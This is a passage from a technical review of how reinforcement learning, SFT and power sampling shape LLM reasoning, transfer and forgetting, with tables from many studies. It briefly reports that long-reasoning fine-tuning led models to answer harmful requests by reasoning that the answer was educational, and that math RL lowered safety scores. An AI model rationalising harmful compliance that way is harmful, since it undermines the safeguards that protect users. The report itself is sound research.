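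In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) used real mathematics problems to apply the idea of training at the edge of a model's ability. They ran three rounds on each of five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. At the start of each round, they sampled up to 256 answers per problem to find which problems the model could solve. They then fine-tuned it on a stronger model's solutions to 20 problems near or just beyond its limit. Finally, they trained it with GRPO on a range of problems chosen to include some it could already solve.

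Averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Before training, there were 538 cases across the five models in which a model failed to solve a test problem within 256 attempts. After training, the models solved 226 of these. The total number of unsolved cases fell only to 350, so the models must also have failed in 38 cases that they had solved before.

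The model also saw about 60 solutions written by a teacher, so RL alone did not produce these gains. The study compares the full method with the base model and ordinary RLVR, so it can't separate the effect of the demonstrations from that of the curriculum. The starting scores are suspiciously low. One of the models had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, yet it solved only 15% of MATH-500 problems on one attempt and none on AIME 2024. Its answers may have been too long for the test or in the wrong format, and a few demonstrations could fix that without teaching mathematics.

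### Conditions for a new skill

These experiments all indicate that a model needs the component steps before RL can combine them, and that training problems should be hard enough to leave room for improvement but easy enough to produce some successes, since GRPO learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all fail. In most of them, earning the reward also had to require the new skill. Rewarding single string functions did not teach composition, and the shortcuts in the grammar spread when the token limit made them necessary.

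The experiments differ in how much of the combination a model must have seen beforehand. Models needed no second-stage demonstrations of composition in the string experiment, but they did need them in the modular arithmetic experiment. In the grammar experiment, chains of ordinary steps were enough.

### From toy tasks to large models

The artificial tasks disprove the strongest version of the sharpening view, that an outcome reward can never produce a useful kind of step absent from the training data. They don't show how often this happens in a large model. A 100-million-parameter model trained only on arithmetic stories has a clear limit at ten operations. A large model's limits are harder to find because its training data includes a little of almost everything, and a combination that looks new may already be in that data.

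The tasks are also unusually tidy, because each has a fixed set of basic operations and a program can check the result exactly. A proof or a scientific argument has no agreed list of component skills, and the hard part may be deciding which step to try. Yuan and colleagues say the result still needs testing in mathematics, coding and science. Experiments on chess offer a richer task in which researchers can still control the pretraining.

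The best support from larger models is indirect. In Wu and colleagues' retest, ProRL's gains held up on only a few puzzles. This would fit the controlled experiments if those puzzles were scarce in the pretraining data, but no one has measured that.

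## What reward training changes inside the model

To find out what reward training changes in a model already trained on web text, researchers look for a small change that makes the base model perform like its RL-trained version. They have tried changing how the base model samples its answers, some of the tokens it writes, its internal activations and its weights.

### Sampling from a sharpened base model

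If RL only sharpens, then sharpening the base model's probabilities directly should work about as well, without any training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this with power sampling, which draws each answer y with a probability proportional to

p(y)^α

where p(y) is the base model's probability for the whole answer. They set α to 4, so an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. This is the same as the reweighting formula for RL with log p(y) as the reward and β at 1/3. The model's own confidence takes the place of the answer key.

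Lowering the temperature differs from power sampling because it sharpens the probabilities one token at a time. Suppose a model starts with step A 40% of the time and then always finishes the same way. The other 60% of the time, it starts with step B and then chooses equally among three endings, so each of those answers has a 20% probability. With α at 4, low-temperature sampling starts with A 16% of the time, while power sampling does so 84% of the time because A leads to the most probable complete answer.

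Summing p(y)^α over every possible answer is infeasible, so Karan and Du approximate the distribution. Their algorithm generates 192 tokens, picks a random position in the text, regenerates everything from there, and keeps or rejects the new version based on the probabilities of both versions. After ten regeneration attempts, it generates the next 192 tokens. On MATH-500, this takes about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

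The scores below are percentages for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. HumanEval is a set of programming problems, and the RL model had trained only on mathematics.

| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| RL with GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Power sampling nearly matched RL on mathematics and beat it on programming. Its answers also stayed more varied, so it did better than the RL model when both had several attempts per problem.

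But a lower temperature alone produced 19.4 of the 25.2 points gained on MATH-500. Random rewards also raise this model's score by about 21 points, so a method can come close to RL here without reproducing much of what the model learns from correct rewards. Karan and Du's largest advantage over RL was 59.8 points, on HumanEval with Phi-3.5-mini, where RL had lowered the model's score below the base model's.

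Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) later found, in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs*, that sharpening helps only if the base model is already fairly well suited to the task. Picking the best of several ordinary samples often did as well or better. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in a second paper called *Reasoning with Sampling*, improved the algorithm by rewriting its output from positions where the model is uncertain about the next token.

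Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested power sampling on harder problems. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, without SFT, and tested it on all 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, after removing duplicates of the 2022 and 2023 problems from the training data. RL raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. Power sampling scored about 10.9%, below the 11.7% the base model scored by always choosing its most probable token. The share of answers that ended in repetition roughly doubled.

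On MATH-500, power sampling recovered between 18% and 27% of the gain from RL for three pairs of models. These figures are lower than Karan and Du's partly because the baseline was sampling at a temperature of 0.6, which already sharpens the base model. With eight attempts per problem, power sampling solved 400 of the 500 problems and ordinary sampling solved 408. Power sampling made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve, which helps on MATH-500 but does little on AIME.

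### Borrowing a few of the RL model's tokens

Zhang and colleagues then used the RL model to override some of the base model's tokens during generation. At every step, both models received the same text. If their most probable next tokens differed, the decoder used the RL model's token. Otherwise, it sampled from the base model as usual. About 4% of the tokens came from the RL model.

| Method | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@16 (%) |
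|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| Base model, with "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5 | 20.8 |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2 | 35.0 |
| The same, with the base model's top token at disagreements | 14.7 | 36.7 |
| RL model's top token at disagreements | 18.4 | 43.3 |
| RL model | 19.3 | 40.0 |

Borrowing tokens recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1 (95% confidence interval 77% to 109%). For the three pairs of models on MATH-500, it recovered between 87% and 107%. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had earlier reported a similar result with Qwen2.5-32B, swapping tokens wherever the two models' probabilities differed by more than a threshold.

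Every answer written this way started with "Alright", the RL model's usual first word. Forcing only this first word on the base model recovered 35% of the gain. The effect seems fragile, since forcing the opening "Alright, I" recovered only 17%. With the first word kept the same, the RL model's later tokens added 5.2 points. Most of that came from which tokens the RL model chose, because using the base model's own top token at the same positions added only 1.5 points.

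Most of those later choices were ordinary changes of wording. In 38 successful answers to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, such changes made up 75% of the replacements, while opening or reflective words made up less than 3%. In one answer, "Wait" came just after a total and led to a check for double counting. But inserting "Wait" by rule lowered accuracy, and so did forcing it whenever it was among the base model's five most probable tokens. Under that second rule, all 282 answers with six or more insertions were wrong, although the RL model writes "Wait" almost six times per answer.

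The RL model could have learned a lot even though it chose only about 250 of the 6,217 tokens in the average mixed answer. Even with only two options for each token, those choices could be combined in about 10^75 ways. Each borrowed token also changes the text that the base model continues from, and the mixed answers were almost twice as long as the base model's own. Similarly, a grandmaster's advice on two moves in a fifty-move game might help a chess amateur play far better, and that advice would draw on much more knowledge than the two moves themselves.

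The base model's confidence predicts well where RL has changed the probabilities most. A classifier using only that confidence ranked a strongly changed position above another position about 97% of the time. Knowing which token to write there is much harder, and the decoder determines this by running the whole RL model at every step.

Borrowing tokens also preserved coverage. With 256 attempts, the RL and base models each solved about 61.5% of the problems, so RL no longer gave an advantage, as in many earlier pass@k tests. The mixed decoder solved 67.5%, which was significantly better than the RL model statistically, but not quite significantly better than the base model. Choosing one of the two models at random for each whole answer, with odds that gave the same pass@1, reached only 61.45%. Mixing tokens can therefore keep most of the accuracy that RL adds while producing more varied answers,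 but it requires running both models.

### Steering the base model's activations

A language model's activations are the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. Researchers can steer the model by adding a vector to its activations, which makes a certain kind of output more likely. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) used steering to separate how to perform a reasoning step, such as backtracking, from when to perform it, since a model might learn either. They studied nine "thinking models", which write out long reasoning before they answer.

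First, they averaged the thinking model's activations over each sentence of its reasoning. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents activations as combinations of a few recurring features. This sorted the sentences into 5 to 15 categories per model, and a language model described each category.

Next, they fed the thinking model's text to its base model and found the positions where the two predicted different next tokens. For each category, they optimised one vector that made the thinking model's token more probable when added to the base model's activations. A small additional network set the vectors' strength.

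Finally, they let the base model write answers, using the thinking model only to determine when and how to steer it. Where the two models disagreed about the next token, the thinking model's activations determined the category, and they steered the base model with the matching vector.

The results below give the percentage of the accuracy gap between the base model and the thinking model that this closed. Open-Reasoner-Zero is a family of zero-RL models, and the R1-Distill models were trained by SFT on DeepSeek-R1's solutions.

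| Thinking model | Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Other MATH problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | RL | 71.3 | 82.7 | 88.3 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | RL | 93.6 | 59.8 | 49.2 |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | SFT | −3.0 | 5.7 | −8.5 |
| R1-Distill 32B | SFT | 31.8 | 14.8 | 12.5 |
| QwQ-32B | SFT, then RL | 29.1 | 14.3 | 16.3 |

The four RL models averaged 76%, with steering on only 5–12% of tokens. The paper's 11% average for distilled models includes QwQ-32B; the four purely distilled models average about 8%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation adds new ones.

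Control experiments on two of the RL models support part of this, showing that both the directions of the vectors and the timing of the steering matter. Random vectors made accuracy worse than no steering, and the right vectors applied in randomly chosen categories recovered only 20–28% of the gap.

The average of 76% obscures a larger shortfall on hard problems, however. For the largest RL model, steering closed almost the whole gap on grade-school problems but only about half of it on competition problems, where new skills would be more likely to show. The remaining half may reflect new mechanisms, or a dozen vectors may just be too crude to close it. The researchers also fitted the vectors to the thinking model's own tokens, so the vectors might have added something the base model lacked. The distilled models are evidence against this, because the same procedure reproduced little of what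 they had learned. But the researchers acknowledge that a better way of fitting the vectors might recover more for distilled models too.

### Features after SFT and after RL

The distilled and RL models in that comparison came from different developers and different data. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained their own, applying SFT and GRPO to the same base models with the same 47,000 mathematics problems. To compare the results, they used a sparse crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but describes several models' activations with one shared set of features. Each feature has a separate output vector for each model. If w_base and w_tuned are the sizes of these vectors, the ratio

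w_tuned / (w_base + w_tuned)

is 0.5 for a feature the two models share equally and approaches 1 for one found only in the tuned model.

Most features had values close to 0.5 after either kind of training. SFT also produced many features above 0.8, while RL produced few. The features most specific to the SFT model appeared early and stayed, whereas those most specific to the RL model kept changing until late in training.

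Both models trained on the same problems, but the SFT model also copied full solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B. Its learning rate was 50 times as high as the RL model's, which alone could explain much of the difference. A fairer comparison would use an SFT model trained on the RL model's own correct answers, at the same learning rate.

Shi and colleagues also looked for features behind the RL models' gains outside mathematics. From five tests of science, medicine and common sense, they selected questions that the base model got wrong and the RL model got right. They found 50 features in one pair of models and 16 in the other that became more active on all five tests. Switching these features off made the RL models get 14–46% of the selected questions wrong, and amplifying them let the base models answer 13–56% correctly.

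How the questions were selected makes these results look stronger than they are. The RL model had answered every selected question correctly and the base model had answered every one incorrectly, so any disturbance could only lower the RL model's score and raise the base model's. On a question with four options, switching from a wrong answer to another option at random gives the right answer a third of the time. The paper reports no control with randomly chosen features, so it doesn't establish that the effect is specific to these features.

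### How few weights change

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared the weights of released models before and after training. RL left 69–96% of the weights effectively unchanged, while SFT left only 6–15% unchanged. The weights that RL changed were spread across nearly all parts of the network. When the team repeated two training runs and allowed only the weights that had changed the first time to change again, the resulting models were almost identical to those from the first runs.

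Much of this sparsity comes from rounding. Developers usually run these models with 16-bit numbers, which round away any change smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight's size. A weight of 0.02 would have to move by about 0.00008, but a typical RL step moves it by 0.000003, so the change shows only after about 26 steps in the same direction. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that about 99% of weights look unchanged after a single step, even though about 99% have nonzero gradients. SFT normally takes larger steps.

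*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter definition of "unchanged" and found that 36–92% of weights were unchanged after RL, compared with 1–19% after SFT. The lowest RL figures were for the two ProRL models, which had trained on the most varied tasks. When the team raised the learning rate, the sparsity largely disappeared. They still think rounding is only part of the explanation, because RL runs from the same model tended to change the same weights even with different data and algorithms.

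Reward training left 86% of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's weights unchanged, but the model is so large that the other 14% amounts to about 94 billion weights.

Limiting the size of the update gives firmer evidence about how much a model learned. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) froze Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained only 13 numbers, which control small fixed adjustments throughout the network. RL raised its score on GSM8K from 76% to 91%, while SFT with 13 numbers reached 83%. They attribute the gap to SFT also having to store the irrelevant details of its examples, whereas a reward separates the relevant details from the rest.

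Thirteen 16-bit numbers hold only 208 bits, which is too little to contain new mathematics, so the knowledge behind the improvement must already have been in the model. Token replacement doesn't support that inference, because every replacement token comes from a fully trained RL model.

This argument covers only the gains a small update can reproduce. On six mathematics tests, training 13 parameters gave the same model about two-thirds of the average gain from training all its weights, and training 196 gave 87%. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training 196 parameters gave only 29% of the gain. That model's AIME 2024 score rose from 13% to 20% with the small update and to 40% with full training. The rest of the gain may involve new skills, or many small adjustments to old ones. Repeating the experiment on the invented grammar, where RL produced shortcuts absent from pretraining, would show whether a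 skill known to be new needs a larger update.

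## Transfer to untrained subjects, and forgetting

Training a model on mathematics can also change how it handles other subjects, because it uses the same weights for all of them. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) made the best-known claim about these side effects, which is that RL teaches a model rules that carry over to new situations, while SFT teaches it to repeat its examples.

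### Playing cards and street directions

The team trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks. In the first, the model combines the values of four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt stated the rule each time. With a king and three 2s, 10 × 2 + 2 + 2 works under the training rule and (13 − 2) × 2 + 2 under the test rule. In the second task, the model follows directions through city streets. Training used compass directions such as "northeast", and the test used relative ones such as "slightly left".

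The figures below are success rates under the changed rules. Those for navigation count individual steps.

| Task | Before (%) | After RL (%) | After SFT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards, shown as images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

A model that scores 1.3% may still know how to navigate, since it gets a step wrong whenever it answers "north" and the only options are left and right. The SFT examples gave the model no reason to read the rule in the prompt, because the rule never changed. But RL also used a single rule, so the lack of variety can't be the whole explanation. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) revisits the card game with more varied rules and prompts.

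RL's gains on the card game were only three to four points. The RL runs also started from a model already trained with SFT, which the team found necessary to stabilise its output format. The experiment therefore compares switching to RL with continuing SFT, and provides little evidence about RL on its own.

### The same mathematics, taught two ways

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 released models and found that gains in mathematics carried over to other subjects more often after RL than after SFT. Released models differ in many ways, so the team also trained one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base with each method, using the same mathematics problems. For SFT, they used solutions generated by the larger Qwen3-32B, keeping only those with correct answers. For RL, they used GRPO with rewards based on the answer key.

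| Average of four tests | Base model (%) | SFT (%) | RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Non-reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

The paper prints 60.0 for RL on other reasoning, but the four scores it lists average 51.0.

Much of the gain in other reasoning comes from one planning test, ACPBench, where the base model scored 10.7%, the SFT model 68.6% and the RL model 65.4%. Without ACPBench, the average rises from 36.6% to 37.5% with SFT and to 46.2% with RL. ACPBench also distorts the paper's transferability index, which divides the average relative gain elsewhere by the average relative gain in mathematics. A second SFT model, trained on solutions without long thinking traces, scored +741.5 on this index for other reasoning, against +79.6 for RL, even though it got worse at coding and medical questions.

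The non-reasoning results also need careful interpretation. The SFT model scored 2.3% on HaluEval, where it had to say "Yes" or "No" to indicate whether an answer contained invented information. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the model probably failed to reply in a format the scoring program could read, which is a real fault but different from losing knowledge.

In *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for losses in component skills such as calculation, fact recall and listing every case. RL kept five such skills fairly even. SFT often strengthened one or two but left others, such as listing cases, below the base model's level.

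### Why a model's own answers disturb it less

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) attributes the difference to where the training answers come from. RL uses on-policy data, meaning answers the current model has just written. Many policies can solve a new task, and learning from its own answers leads the model to one close to where it started, whereas demonstrations can pull it towards a distant one.

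Their toy task shows how this works. A small network sees a handwritten digit and has to name any digit that is even if the image is even, or odd if it is odd. Suppose it sees a 4 and gives "4" a probability of 0.5, each of the other even digits 0.1, and the odd digits 0.1 in total. Removing the wrong answers and rescaling the rest gives "4" a probability of 0.56 and the other even digits 0.11 each. The distance from the old policy is

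D_KL(new ‖ old) = Σ new × log(new / old) = log(1/0.9) ≈ 0.11

If the demonstrations always answer "0" for even digits, the model ends up putting all its probability on "0", and the distance is log(1/0.1), or about 2.3. Both policies are always right, but this one has moved over 20 times as far.

The researchers had also taught the network to recognise pictures of clothing, and they measured how much of that skill it lost while training on digits. They plotted this loss against the KL distance on the digit task, measured in the opposite direction, from the old model to the new one. RL and SFT runs fell on the same curve, which explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Measures of how much the weights had changed explained 34% to 58% of it.

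They then built a set of SFT labels with the smallest possible KL distance from the original model. Training on these labels caused less forgetting than RL did, so RL limits forgetting only by keeping the model close to the original.

In the language-model experiments, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was trained on mathematics, chemistry or tool use, with dozens of settings for each method and no KL penalty. RL left scores on unrelated tests almost unchanged, while SFT lowered them as the model improved at the new task. KL distance explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. The paper attributes the weaker fit to noisy measurements, but other causes are possible.

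Chen, Razin and colleagues (*Retaining by Doing*, 2025) found the same contrast in larger models. Their SFT data came from Llama 3.3 70B. The figures show the change on the trained task and the average change on the other tests, both in percentage points.

| Model and trained task | SFT, trained task | SFT, other tests | GRPO, trained task | GRPO, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction following | +25.2 | −27.8 | +18.4 | −3.4 |
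| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | +11.1 | −38.5 | +14.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | +25.5 | −36.4 | +60.4 | +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction following | +24.2 | −5.6 | +17.0 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, general knowledge | +9.4 | −14.6 | +8.4 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Countdown | +10.4 | −29.2 | +29.2 | +0.3 |

Removing the KL penalty made little difference except for Llama models trained on instruction following. Models trained with a simpler RL algorithm that lacks GRPO's advantage estimates learned less but also forgot little. On-policy data is therefore the most likely reason that RL causes little forgetting.

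The answers also have to come from a recent version of the model. SFT on correct answers the model wrote before training still caused severe forgetting, but collecting new ones at the start of each pass through the data prevented most of it. Developers can therefore get much of RL's protection against forgetting without sampling at every step.

Chen and colleagues also explain why this result contradicts the common intuition that RL should forget more than SFT. RL with a KL penalty minimises D_KL(π ‖ π*), where π* is the ideal policy, which lets a model concentrate on one part of π* and ignore the rest. SFT minimises D_KL(π* ‖ π), which penalises leaving out any part. In a simulation where the policy was a single bell curve, RL forgot more, with its overlap with the old task falling by 0.70, compared with 0.64 for SFT. When the policy had two bell curves, one for each task, RL moved the curve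 for the new task and left the other almost unchanged, while SFT's overlap with the old task fell by 0.12. The second case seems closer to a language model, which can behave differently on different prompts.

However, they found that KL distance does not always track forgetting in their experiments, so a small distance is no guarantee.

### Better demonstrations

Two later papers argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to SFT. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) first reproduced the weak transfer by training Qwen3-14B-Base for one pass through 20,480 mathematics solutions. When training continued to eight passes, scores on several other subjects fell at first, then recovered and rose above the base model's. Answers became very long during the dip and shortened during the recovery.

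Repeating problems helped more than adding new ones. With the same number of training steps, eight passes through 2,500 problems gave 59.9% on GPQA, compared with 46.8% for one pass through 20,000.

The kind of solution mattered as well. These are the scores of Qwen3-14B after each kind of SFT.

| Training data | AIME 2024 (%) | Coding (%) | GPQA (%) | Instruction following (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
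| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics with long reasoning | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| The same, with the thinking removed | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Lower-quality mathematics solutions | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Countdown with long reasoning | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

Fine-tuning on solutions to Countdown raised the model's GPQA score by nearly nine points, though the solutions can't have taught it any science. They probably taught it habits such as checking and backtracking, which agrees with Gandhi and colleagues' findings on preparing models for RL. Weaker models copied the length of the solutions but benefited little. All these gains are relative to the base model, so they show that SFT can transfer but not that it matches RL.

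The long reasoning also made models less safe. It led them to answer harmful requests, for example by concluding that the answer was for education. This happened much less when the training solutions had no thinking.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues pointed out in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (November 2026) that RL usually learns from far more answers than SFT. In their experiments, RL used eight rollouts per problem, while ordinary SFT used one correct solution. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on 12 general reasoning tasks, where RL raised the average score from 33.8% to 43.8%.

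SFT with one solution per problem matched RL in mathematics but did worse on the general tasks. With about 39,000 correct solutions, as many as RL had seen, SFT nearly matched RL on those tasks. Adding about 98,000 wrong solutions let it match RL, perhaps because failed attempts still contain useful steps. The best mixture did better than RL on the general tasks, but with Qwen3-8B-Base the best mixture only tied, at 42.6% to 42.5%.

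To explain the effect of scale, the researchers had another model label the methods used in the solutions. It identified 138 methods, most of them rare. Larger training sets contained more of the rare methods, and models trained on these sets used those methods more often on general questions.

The result is a weaker argument against RL than it first appears, because 90% of the solutions in the mixture that beat RL came from the RL-trained model. A developer would have to run RL first to make the data. The result does support the conclusion from *RL's Razor* that the source of the answers matters more than the algorithm.

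### Two models trained on the same problems

RL can cause forgetting too. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT for 200 steps each with GRPO, using the 48,000 mathematics problems from the study by Huan and colleagues. On eight of 14 tests outside mathematics, one model's score rose and the other's fell. The table shows some of the results in per cent.

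| Test | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Gemma, before | Gemma, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (trained subject) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Common sense about time | 50.0 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
| Tool use | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Questions in a conversation | 11.8 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 |
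| Instruction following (IFEval) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

Gemma had already learned to follow instructions, while Qwen was a base model, so Qwen had more to gain from simply learning to answer properly. Gemma also improved little at mathematics, and some of its other changes are small enough that they could be noise.

RL on the same problems moved the same Qwen model's HaluEval score in opposite directions in the two studies. The score rose from 35.7% to 40.7% in the earlier study and fell from 35.8% to 29.1% in this one. The earlier run also reached 55.7% on AIME 2024, so the training settings must have differed in ways that affected the results.

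Some losses come from how the model presents its answer. One tool-use question required a single request for five facts about axolotls. The base model made the request and stopped. The RL model made the same request but then invented further conversation and repeated the request, so it failed the question.

### Wider and narrower coverage

RL on mathematics also changed Qwen's coverage, which rose on some tests and fell on others.

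| Test | Pass@1, before (%) | Pass@1, after (%) | Pass@1024, before (%) | Pass@1024, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoxNet | 3.8 | 9.9 | 34.0 | 51.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7 | 33.5 | 90.0 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0 | 24.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
| GPQA | 36.7 | 46.0 | 100.0 | 97.5 |

When Wu and colleagues retested the first ProRL model, BoxNet was one of the puzzles on which it kept its lead. Here the model improved on BoxNet without any training on puzzles. Gemma's coverage of BoxNet also rose, from 16% to 30%, although its pass@1 fell. The AIME results are much weaker evidence, because each change amounts to two questions out of 30, and three of the four questions involved depended on one to three correct answers out of 1,024.

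Adding 5,000 coding problems to the training raised BoxNet coverage further, to 67%. It also raised pass@1 on the CodeContests programming test from 19.7% to 31.6%, but lowered coverage there from 63.1% to 60.5%.

### Choosing a strategy, then carrying it out

Cheng and colleagues compared 16 answers from Qwen before mathematics RL with 16 answers after it, on each of 240 questions. They used a language model to sort the answers by solution strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the RL model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in the base model's 16 answers. These strategies may not be new to the model, since 16 samples can easily miss a rare one.

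Their theory splits an answer into a strategy z and its execution y:

π(z, y | x) = π(z | x) × π(y | x, z)

where x is the problem. RL on one problem makes some strategies more likely, and the change spreads to other problems that look similar to the model. For a single training problem x and a new problem x′,

π_new(z | x′) ∝ π_old(z | x′) × [π_new(z | x) / π_old(z | x)]^c

where c measures how much the model's internal descriptions of the two problems overlap. With several training problems, the factors multiply.

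Suppose a model has two strategies, algebra and trying every case. Only algebra works on the training problem, and RL raises its share from 40% to 90%. RL has then multiplied the share of algebra by a factor of 0.9/0.4 = 2.25 and the share of trying every case by a factor of 0.1/0.6 ≈ 0.17.

Two new tasks each have an overlap of 0.5 with the training problem, and the model initially chooses algebra 30% of the time on both. The first is a physics question that only algebra can solve, and the model carries the algebra out correctly 80% of the time. The second is a scheduling puzzle that the model can solve only by trying every case, which it does correctly 50% of the time. Because c is 0.5, we take the square root of each factor. Algebra's weight becomes 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45 and the other strategy's becomes 0.7 × 0.41 = 0.29, so the model now chooses algebra 61% of the time on both tasks.

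| Share of algebra on the training problem | Share on the new tasks | Physics, pass@1 | Puzzle, pass@1 | Puzzle, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (before RL) | 30% | 24% | 35% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 61% | 49% | 19% | 97% |
| 99.9% | 94% | 75% | 3% | 37% |

The model can still execute both strategies as well as before, but it now almost never uses the one the puzzle requires. At first only pass@1 drops, and then further training reduces coverage too.

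The same mechanism can widen coverage. If training eliminates the strategies that take up 99% of the probability on a new problem, each remaining strategy becomes 100 times as likely. A valid strategy that the model used once in 10,000 attempts would then appear once in 100. If the model executes it reliably, pass@1024 rises from about 10% to nearly 100%, even though the model has learned no new strategy.

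The results on one CodeContests problem look like those on the starved puzzle. It asks for the sum of the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers, which a program can compute quickly if it sorts the list first. The base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts. After RL on mathematics and code, the model failed every time because all its programs were too slow. On another problem, about switching on lamps, the model went from no correct answers to 74.

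The theory also suggests why SFT causes more forgetting than RL. If two strategies solve a training problem, RL keeps both in their original proportions, whereas SFT keeps only the one in the demonstration. SFT on solutions from Qwen3-32B lowered Gemma's scores on all 14 outside tests and Qwen's on ten. The difference may be because Qwen was already more likely to use the teacher's strategies. But these SFT runs lasted only one and a half passes through the data, which Ren and colleagues would regard as too short.

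The theory assumes a fixed list of strategies, so we can't use it to determine whether RL ever adds new ones. It also fits the results only in broad terms, because the researchers did not measure the overlap between real problems.

### What predicts transfer

A high score in the trained subject is a poor predictor of performance in other subjects. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, Qwen reached 63.0% on AIME 2024 after SFT and 33.1% after RL, but SFT lowered ten of its scores in untrained subjects, while RL lowered only six. Their fitted training curves also predicted later scores less reliably for coding and planning than for mathematics.

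KL distance from the starting model, measured on the new task, is the best-tested predictor of forgetting, and a developer can measure it during training without knowing which old skills are at risk. It does not predict gains on other tasks, since a model can stay close to its starting point without improving on them.

Similarity between subjects helps only sometimes. The extra coding problems raised Qwen's coding and planning scores above those from training on mathematics alone, but its tool use score fell further, from 22.7% to 20.6%, and its instruction-following score from 59.6% to 56.7%. If the strategy theory is right, transfer depends on whether the new task needs a strategy that the training rewards. At present, researchers can usually find this out only by testing the trained model.

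The most consistent losses were in tasks that need little reasoning. RL on mathematics lowered both models' scores for following instructions, spotting invented facts and handling harmful requests correctly. Qwen's scores on the two safety tests fell by about eight points each, and Gemma's by less than two. A developer who tests only mathematics, code and science would miss these losses.

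## How preference and safety rewards affect capability

Developers also reward behaviour that they can't check against an answer key, such as being helpful, honest or careful with dangerous requests. Training for such behaviour can lower a model's scores on unrelated skills, which researchers call the alignment tax. In published experiments, the drop ranges from nothing measurable to half of a model's reasoning score.

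### Learning a reward from comparisons

People are usually more consistent at choosing the better of two answers than at grading each one. OpenAI relied on this to train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's own answers, four to nine at a time, so that each ranking gave up to 36 pairs.

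A reward model with 6 billion parameters then learned to give each answer a score r. Its loss for one pair is

−log σ(r_w − r_l)

where r_w is the score of the answer the contractor preferred, r_l is the score of the other, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference into a probability. If the preferred answer scores two points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the probability is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13. Adding the same number to every score changes nothing.

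The reward model predicted the choices of the contractors who supplied its training data 72.4% of the time, about as often as those contractors agreed with each other. It predicted other contractors' choices 69.6% of the time.

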